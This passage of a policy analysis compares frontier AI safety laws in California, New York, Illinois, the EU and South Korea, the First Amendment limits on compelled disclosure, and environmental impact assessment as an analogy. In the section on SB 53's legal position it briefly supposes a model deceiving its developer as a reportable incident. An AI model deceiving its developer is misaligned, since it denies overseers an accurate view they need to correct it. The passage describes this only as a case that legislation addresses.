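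California also leaves the use of outside evaluators optional, as CSIS notes. The company must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose in its transparency report how far they were involved, but it could write that it relies on its own staff. The company also decides which changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new transparency report, and its framework must explain how it makes that decision. If it sets a high bar for a substantial change, a series of moderate updates could go without a report.

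SB 53 requires risk assessment only indirectly. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses risk, follow that framework, and summarise in its transparency report the assessments it carried out under the framework. No section requires a developer to test each model for each danger, so the thoroughness of the testing depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. Similarly, the state receives a summary of "any" assessment of internal use, so the number of those assessments also depends on the framework.

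A bad result has no automatic consequences either. If the example company found that its model could help a small group cause thousands of deaths, it would have to summarise the finding and take whatever steps its framework prescribes. If the framework called for senior managers to weigh the risk against the benefits, they could do so and release the model. In its findings at the start of the act, the legislature states that public safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no later section makes this a duty.

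California's government has since moved towards setting the content itself. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all developers (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Until the legislature acts on these proposals, each company sets its own minimum. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

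### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Developers decide what their frameworks contain, and the duty to comply is meant to stop them from ignoring what they wrote. Without that duty, letting them choose the content would achieve little.

Before 2026, a developer that promised to test every model for biological risk and then skipped the test would mainly have faced bad publicity. Under SB 53, if the promise is in the developer's framework, the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty by showing that the test did not take place, without having to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. This is useful because danger is hard to measure in this field, and a court can decide whether the company followed its framework without deciding how much risk is too much.

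However, the act makes precise promises legally riskier for developers than vague ones, even though precise promises are more valuable. For example, one developer might promise in its framework not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tried for 200 hours to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse, while another promises to "apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". If both developers stop testing after 50 hours, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that 50 hours were appropriate.

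The fine is too small to explain much of this effect. If the attorney general had a 50% chance of winning against the first developer and a 2% chance against the second, the expected penalty for a single violation would be at most $500,000 or $20,000, and neither figure matters to a company with billions in revenue. A company's lawyers have better reasons to prefer flexible wording, because a court case would also bring publicity and legal costs and expose internal documents that plaintiffs in other lawsuits might use. The penalty alone would not make a company keep a costly promise either. If keeping it delayed a release by a month and cost $200 million in sales, breaking it would be cheaper unless a court counted a great many separate violations, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them.

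A developer can also change its framework. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but the act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old. The wording appears to let a company amend its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish the amendment a few weeks later, although the model's transparency report must not mislead readers in the meantime. A company may also keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate policy. The duty to comply covers only the framework, so the company would not have to follow the separate policy, although the ban on false statements would still apply to it.

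Developers do face some pressure to publish detailed frameworks. Customers, investors, journalists and employees can compare them, and an empty one would look bad. The attorney general could also argue that a page of generalities does not "describe" an approach. In the online discussion of SB 53, tlevin thought the act probably does require sufficiently detailed statements, depending on how the state implements it. No court has ruled on how much detail is enough.

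Precise wording is of little use if nobody can check whether the company followed it. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill he signed "does a little, not enough".

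### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the list of incidents, the grounds for redaction and the ban on misleading statements. A developer can therefore use largely the same documents in all three states. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts together as a de facto national standard. The acts differ mainly in deadlines, supervision and penalties.

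| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency agrees to |
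| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | As in New York |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
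| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. This gives the attorney general a better basis for challenging an empty framework, but the act sets no minimum for the safeguards themselves. Unlike the other two acts, it contains no whistleblower protections.

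The larger difference is the new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, the office can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. New York could therefore demand fuller disclosure without passing another law. It is doubtful that the office could also set a minimum level of safety, since its power is to implement the act's existing provisions and to improve "safety and transparency" through reporting. In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that would add minimum standards for frameworks by statute.

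New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and contains nothing about risk, so the rule only superficially resembles a licence. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Illinois has an almost identical rule.

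Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its duties start in stages, which legal commentators have read differently. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the date of 1 January 2028 only in the provisions on frameworks and audits. It sets a date of 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement. It gives no separate date for the provisions on transparency reports, incident reports and false statements, which suggests that they apply when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, one summary in the National Law Review dates the transparency and incident reports to 2028. The later date would make some practical sense for the risk summaries in a transparency report, because these cover assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until then, but this reason does not apply to incident reports.

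Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act. It also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies. Like California and New York, Illinois can let a developer satisfy some state duties by following an equivalent federal rule. All three states require the federal rule to have comparable incident reporting, and Illinois also requires it to mandate comparable outside audits.

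### The European Union's duties and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers that sell in Europe. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate its systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Unlike under SB 53, the duties to assess and mitigate do not depend on what the company has written in a framework. But the act does not specify how far the company must reduce a risk.

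The EU's concept of systemic risk is also broader than California's catastrophic risk. CSIS explains that it includes large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm, and that the EU does not require a minimum number of deaths.

The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't must show it another way. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta declined and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

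The example developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the compute threshold. If it has signed the code, it then has four weeks to complete a safety framework. It has another five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. It must examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks.

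For each risk, the company usually defines a series of tiers. It must base them on the model's capabilities, though it may also use other metrics, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk at the model's current tier is acceptable, allowing for the code's safety margin. If not, it must act, for example by strengthening safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It has committed to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

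SB 53 contains no comparable commitment. The code's commitment limits results, as SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk does, but lets each company set the limit. If two developers find that their models double a trained chemist's chance of making a nerve agent, one that has set its highest acceptable tier below that level must hold its model back, while one that has set it higher may proceed. Each has followed the code if it can justify its choice.

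The company must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would stop being acceptable. The company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. For their most capable models, companies generally have to update the report at least every six months.

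The European regulator therefore sees far more than California's, which receives the same version of a transparency report as the public. The European rules may give the public less than California's do, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In practice, a global developer writes documents for both systems, and Europeans can read what it publishes for California.

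The code's incident deadlines depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach. If thieves had copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even though it would not have to report the theft to California.

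### What changed in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models became binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, which could plausibly affect when it releases a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

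A company still defines its own risk tiers and decides first whether a risk is acceptable, but the Commission can now reject its reasoning and act against the model. Neither the act nor the code gives a figure for acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to do this without one. A developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would then have to consider what level of risk the law permits.

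South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a simpler version of the same duties. It requires operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government announced that it would not impose any fines for at least the first year.

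## Whether a government may compel a company to publish its view of a risk

The American laws face a constitutional objection that does not arise in the same form in Europe or South Korea. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, which courts read to include the freedom to stay silent, and this protection extends to companies. A statute that requires a developer to publish its assessment of a catastrophic risk compels speech, and the developer can ask a court to strike it down.

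### The three tests

The result depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out what the state must show under each.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

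Courts are more lenient with laws regulating commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Under the Central Hudson test, also called intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

The Zauderer test is the most lenient. It comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising and covers disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The state must show that the disclosure is reasonably related to its interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws that qualify for this test.

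Suppose a state orders ladder makers to publish how many people their ladders injured last year. Under Zauderer, the state would need to show only that the number is undisputed, relevant to buyers and easy to supply. Under Central Hudson, it would also have to show that publication helps buyers or reduces injuries, and that a less burdensome requirement would not achieve this. Under strict scrutiny, the makers could argue that the state should collect the figures from hospitals and publish them itself.

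Until recently, courts usually applied Zauderer to factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to make certain statements about their services. The court held that anything connected with abortion was controversial. Companies have since argued, with mixed success, that other subjects are controversial too. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a local rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiofrequency exposure. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. In the glyphosate case, *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the warnings failed even intermediate scrutiny because California had less burdensome ways to convey its own message.

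Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. If scientific disagreement alone makes a statement controversial, a state would struggle to defend any compelled warning about a risk that researchers still dispute.

### Reports on children's safety and content moderation

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, one of two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions on companies' reports about their own conduct, a technology trade association challenged a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children and how they would reduce them. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech because the law made businesses give opinions on whether children might see harmful content. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

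The court objected that this law made companies judge which speech was bad for children, which came close to enlisting them as censors. It allowed that a state might require businesses to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government.

Litigation over the rest of the children's law continued. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) describes a second ruling, from March 2026, in which the court lifted most of a broader injunction but found terms such as "material detriment" to children too vague to enforce. The court also repeated that anyone who wants a law struck down in all its applications carries a heavy burden.

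*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to tell the state how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to supply statistics on the posts they flagged in each category (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). A lower court had approved the law under Zauderer. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports because they made companies take positions on politically charged subjects in categories chosen by the state. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the panel suggested a state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

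### Climate figures and climate judgments

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which dealt with both duties to report figures and duties to report judgments. The case concerned two climate disclosure laws that California passed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

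Under SB 253, Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 from other sources in its supply chain and among its customers. The court let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead. It treated the figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets". Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

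The court then applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the easier Zauderer test applied. It accepted that California had substantial interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, and credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It rejected a third interest, preventing misleading speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California had not shown that companies' statements about climate change routinely mislead people.

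Scope 3 reporting failed strict scrutiny because it concerns other companies' emissions. A reporting company would have to collect data from suppliers and customers or use industry averages, and the court thought the results too inaccurate, and too loosely connected to investors' decisions, to justify the requirement.

SB 261 failed for a reason that matters more for AI, which is that the court considered the required statements subjective and value-laden, on a politically contested subject and within a framework set by the state. To describe its climate risk, a company must predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and assess how climate change should affect its strategy. California argued at the hearing that companies only had to report what they do about climate change, not what they think of climate policy, but the judges were not persuaded. Mondaq's *What's Next For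 SB 253 And SB 261?* reports that the state's lawyer said, as an example, that a company can disclose supply risks arising from the war in Ukraine.

They also thought California had gentler options, such as publicising existing disclosures, giving companies incentives to report voluntarily, or regulating emissions directly (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

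All three judges agreed about SB 261, but Judge Mark Bennett, who had also joined the *X Corp.* decision, dissented in part because he would have blocked all of SB 253 as well. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that a company's emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If the full court or the Supreme Court adopted this view, even purely factual disclosures by AI developers could face strict scrutiny unless they were closely connected to a sale.

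The decision is preliminary because the court ruled only on which claims are likely to succeed, and the district court still has to hear the full case. The district court must also decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could be invalidated too. The statute has a severability clause, which favours the state. Petitions for rehearing were due by 23 November unless the court granted an extension, and it is unclear whether either side filed a petition.

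### xAI and training data

The first of these disputes to involve an AI developer is over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague.

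On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He held that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say by exposing bias in the data. Bernal answered that the remarks about bias came from a labour group that supported the bill, not from the statute, and that a customer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes the ruling at length.

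Bernal was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but chose Central Hudson over Zauderer because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California asks for more than it needs.

xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions on climate and drug-price disclosure, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The drug case concerned an Oregon law of 2018 under which manufacturers must report pricing information to a state agency. Judge Lucy Koh (2025), in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, wrote the opinion that rejected the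 industry's challenge. But the panel had questions for California too. Judge Danielle Forrest asked where its power to demand information would end, as Popular AI (2026) recounts in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in effect.

A ruling confined to training data would have little effect on SB 53, but a broader one could affect almost every AI disclosure law in the country, because xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes opponents of the suit who expect California to win but fear the consequences if it loses. They argue that even unsuccessful suits could do some damage, since temporary injunctions might suspend laws for months while models become more capable.

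### Applying the distinction to SB 53

No court appears to have ruled on SB 53, so its legal position can only be inferred from these cases. They suggest that some of its duties would withstand a legal challenge better than others.

| What SB 53 requires | Fact or judgment | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses, contact details | Fact about a product | Training-data summaries |
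| Publication of safety policies the company already follows | Fact | Existing moderation policies in *X Corp.* |
| Test results and the role of outside evaluators | Fact about the company's own work | Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Mostly fact | Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| Thresholds for when a capability could pose a catastrophic risk | Partly judgment | SB 261 |
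| Conclusions of catastrophic risk assessments | Judgment and prediction | SB 261 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, sent to the state | Judgment, but confidential | Reports in *NetChoice* |

Some entries are less clear than they look. An incident report is factual if it covers a case where someone has stolen a model's weights and people have died. But if a model has deceived its developer, the company must also judge whether the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Publishing an existing policy is factual, but SB 53 also makes developers write one, and the *X Corp.* panel discussed only existing policies. Most large developers had safety policies before the act, so this objection would mainly help a company that had none.

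The duty to summarise conclusions about catastrophic risk is the most open to legal challenge. A challenger could argue that it requires developers to make a prediction about a subject on which scientists and politicians disagree, using the state's definition of catastrophe. Part of that prediction concerns would-be attackers, about whom a developer knows little more than a retailer knows about the emissions of its suppliers' suppliers.

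California would have good answers to a compelled-speech challenge. The developer chooses its own method, reaches its own conclusion and may report that the risk is negligible. It does not have to say how AI ought to affect society, whereas SB 261 asked companies how climate change should shape their plans. The risk also comes from the developer's own product. And a statement such as "our staff assessed this model and concluded that it gives little help to bioweapon makers" is factual in the sense that it records what the staff concluded. However, a court could say the same of almost any compelled opinion, and the climate ruling suggests that the Ninth Circuit would look at what the company had to decide to write the statement.

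If a judge applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would be an easier interest to defend than informing investors. Showing that the law is narrowly tailored would be harder, because a developer could argue that California should test models itself, pay companies to report, or prohibit dangerous releases outright. A prohibition would restrict developers far more than SB 53 does, but it can be easier to defend under the First Amendment because it regulates conduct.

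Even under intermediate scrutiny, the state could also have difficulty providing evidence. In the climate case, California could point to studies of what reporting had achieved. No comparable studies exist for frontier AI, so the state would probably have to rely on the value of the information and on results from other industries.

The act could survive the loss of one clause, but some of its duties depend on others. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the attorney general could no longer fine a company for breaking the promises in its framework, because the act would no longer require that document. The ban on misleading statements is different because it compels nobody to speak. The government has wide power to prohibit misleading commercial speech, though an executive's remarks in a public debate about AI would have stronger protection than a claim in a sales brochure.

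Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, to connect them to a product and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A state that followed this advice might replace a summary of catastrophic risk with a list of the tests a developer ran, the scores, the hours spent trying to defeat its safeguards and the number of successful attempts. Such a list would be easier to defend and to check, but it would leave out much of what readers need. Anthropic's biology tests, for instance, were inconclusive, and readers would have learned less from the scores without the company's reasoning.

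### Product information and confidential filing

Defenders of AI disclosure can argue that safety information about a product for sale has always been ordinary commercial speech. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), by two lawyers who oppose xAI's suit, compares a training-data summary to an ingredient label and cites the duties to disclose drugs' side effects and defects in cars. Drug labels are an especially useful precedent for SB 53 because a statement about side effects often combines trial data with expert judgment about what may happen to future patients.

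The comparison is weaker for people who never use the product. A patient reads about side effects before taking a pill, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be the developer's customers. California could answer that business customers want to know whether a model is dangerous, and that investors care about a product that might cause a billion dollars in damage. Sokhansanj and Arnold also see a possible pattern in recent cases, though not a formal rule, of judges being more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. Judges are likely to view catastrophic risk summaries with the same suspicion.

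A state could also require companies to send their judgments to an agency without publishing them. This interferes less with what a company says publicly, and officials can assess claims that casual readers cannot. SB 53 already requires this for risks from internal use, where the commercial-speech argument is weakest because the model may not be on sale.

Confidentiality does not remove the constitutional question. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to confidential reports to the attorney general. A stronger point for SB 53 is the court's remark that a state might require reports on risks other than exposure to disfavoured speech. A state has much stronger grounds for worrying about nerve agents than about content that might upset a teenager, even if, as a developer might argue, a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon are also speech.

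Federal courts in New York and Illinois belong to other circuits, so the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind them and they could reach different results. Judges outside the Ninth Circuit have also blocked disclosure laws. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma suspended a law that required firms advising shareholders on voting to disclose more about their recommendations, after similar rulings in Kansas, Indiana and Texas.

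### Trade secrets and federal law

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. Whether forced disclosure amounts to a taking depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably have expected, when developing the information, to keep it confidential. AB 2013 is somewhat vulnerable to a takings claim because it covers models released as early as 2022, before the law existed. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic published general summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance would expose real secrets.

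Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Judge Bernal found xAI's account of its secrets too "generalized" and "abstract" to justify blocking the law. He left open whether better evidence could change the result. xAI has since told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. SB 53 is less vulnerable to such claims because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

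Federal law could also override, or preempt, the state acts. The groups that challenged the climate laws argued that the federal Clean Air Act preempted them, but the November ruling dealt only with the groups' speech claims. Congress has not passed a comparable statute for frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify any whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would still have to persuade a court or Congress to act. A federal disclosure law would raise the same speech question, because the First Amendment also binds Congress.

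Other democracies protect free expression without creating the same obstacle. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but allows limits that are proportionate and serve a recognised public purpose. A European court can weigh the burden of a disclosure duty against its benefits without a strong presumption against the duty. European data protection law has long required companies to write assessments of the risks they create. The EU's Code of Practice goes further than SB 53 by having developers explain to the regulator why they consider a risk acceptable. An American state that made developers publish that explanation would be requiring a value judgment as well as a prediction, and the Ninth Circuit objected to both in SB 261.

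## Environmental impact assessment

Environmental impact assessment, the oldest duty of this kind, avoids the speech problem because the government studies its own decisions. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in January 1970, requires US federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. It does not limit the damage they may then accept. Agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements in the law's first decade. By the mid-1980s, more than two dozen US states, Canada and most members of the European Community had adopted some version of the procedure.

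### From proposal to lawsuit

An agency first decides how much study a proposal needs, which is called screening. It can exclude categories of action that normally do no significant harm. For other proposals, it writes a short environmental assessment if significant effects are unlikely or it does not know whether to expect any. A major action with significant effects requires a full environmental impact statement. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes these levels. It is a notice from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises on the Act.

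A proposed railway in Utah illustrates the later steps. In 2020 seven Utah counties asked the federal Surface Transportation Board to approve an 88-mile line connecting the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area the size of Maryland, to the national rail network. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) recounts what followed.

The board had to decide which effects to study and in what depth, a step called scoping. It fully examined how building and running the line would affect wetlands, air and wildlife. It gave less attention to the extra oil drilling the line might encourage in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast, because it had no authority over wells or refineries.

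An agency must also compare the proposal with feasible alternatives. When the US Forest Service studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State, it compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. A forecast that a resort will drive away deer is much more useful alongside a forecast for a resort half the size.

In October 2020 the board published a draft statement on the railway. It held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Federal regulations had long required agencies to seek comments from the public and other government bodies, and to respond to serious opposing views in the final statement. The final statement, published in August 2021, ran to more than 3,600 pages, although Justice Sonia Sotomayor later pointed out that about 3,000 of them were supporting material. In December 2021 the board approved the line after concluding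 that the economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

Opponents can then go to court. Congress may not have expected this in 1970, but an appeals court allowed such suits in 1971, and they became the main way to enforce the Act. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued over the railway. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that the board should have studied drilling and refining more thoroughly, and it cancelled the statement and the approval. The board could still improve the study and approve the line again, but construction had not begun by May 2025.

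### The ski resort and the deer

The best-known ruling on what the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not require is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a proposed ski resort. The Forest Service had predicted that the resort itself would not measurably affect air quality, but that new homes and visitors in the valley below would, mainly by burning wood. Development in the valley also threatened a herd of mule deer. State and county governments controlled most of this land, so the Forest Service listed measures that others could take, such as limiting wood stoves, and left the details for later.

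Four groups sued, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to reduce the harm before it could issue a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, writing that NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency must discuss possible remedies in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but it does not have to adopt any of them. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the valley to lose its entire deer herd.

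The court still expected that officials would discover problems before committing money, and that publication would give other authorities time to respond. Something like this happened in the Methow Valley, where the Forest Service, the federal and state environmental agencies and the county signed an agreement to take certain protective measures after the study came out. The Ninth Circuit doubted that the agreement would achieve anything, because its aims were vague and most of the work fell to bodies that had no part in issuing the permit.

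NEPA also operates alongside laws that limit environmental harm, such as the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act. If an impact statement shows that a project would break one of these laws, the agency cannot simply decide that the benefits outweigh the harm. AI developers face few comparable legal limits on the risks they assess.

The ruling also dealt with rare and severe harm. Under regulations from the late 1970s, an agency that lacked important information had to describe the worst case and how likely it was. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality instead required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider remote but severe harms, but the council had been persuaded by critics that the old rule gave too much weight to speculation. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the change.

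This choice would matter more for AI than for ski resorts. A worst-case rule would make a developer describe a catastrophe nobody can rule out, even if the evidence for it is thin. A rule based on accepted methods might let the developer write very little, because researchers have hardly any accepted methods for estimating such risks.

### The railway ruling and the end of the common rules

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the railway decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Three of the eight agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges should defer to an agency's choices about the length, detail and scope of an environmental impact statement as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

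Agencies also no longer need to study the effects of separate projects that their decision might encourage, even when those effects are foreseeable. The railway board therefore had to consider soil erosion from the railway's embankments but not pollution from new oil wells. An AI law with a similar rule would be nearly useless against misuse, because misuse happens through the decisions of people outside the company.

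The U.S. Supreme Court added that a flawed statement does not necessarily invalidate the approval. A judge may let the project go ahead unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have rejected it after a fuller study. This test is hard for opponents to meet, because an agency that wants a project can nearly always say that more information would not have changed its decision.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the *Seven County* decision is new. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Supreme Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that the Court had never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge, and says the new element is how firmly it corrected the lower courts. The practical effect is clearer, and Marotta, Stempel and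 Raphael, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expect more projects to proceed even where a court finds a mistake in the environmental review.

The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its detailed federal rules at about the same time. Since 1978 this single set of regulations had governed how every agency carried out a review. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the council had no authority to issue binding rules, and in January 2025 President Trump directed it to rescind the regulations, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). The council removed them through an interim rule the next month and made the removal final on 8 January 2026.

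The council's request for public comment on the removal shows how little a comment period can achieve. It received about 108,000 submissions, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique public comments. None changed the council's conclusion, and the interim rule had already taken effect 15 days after the comment period closed.

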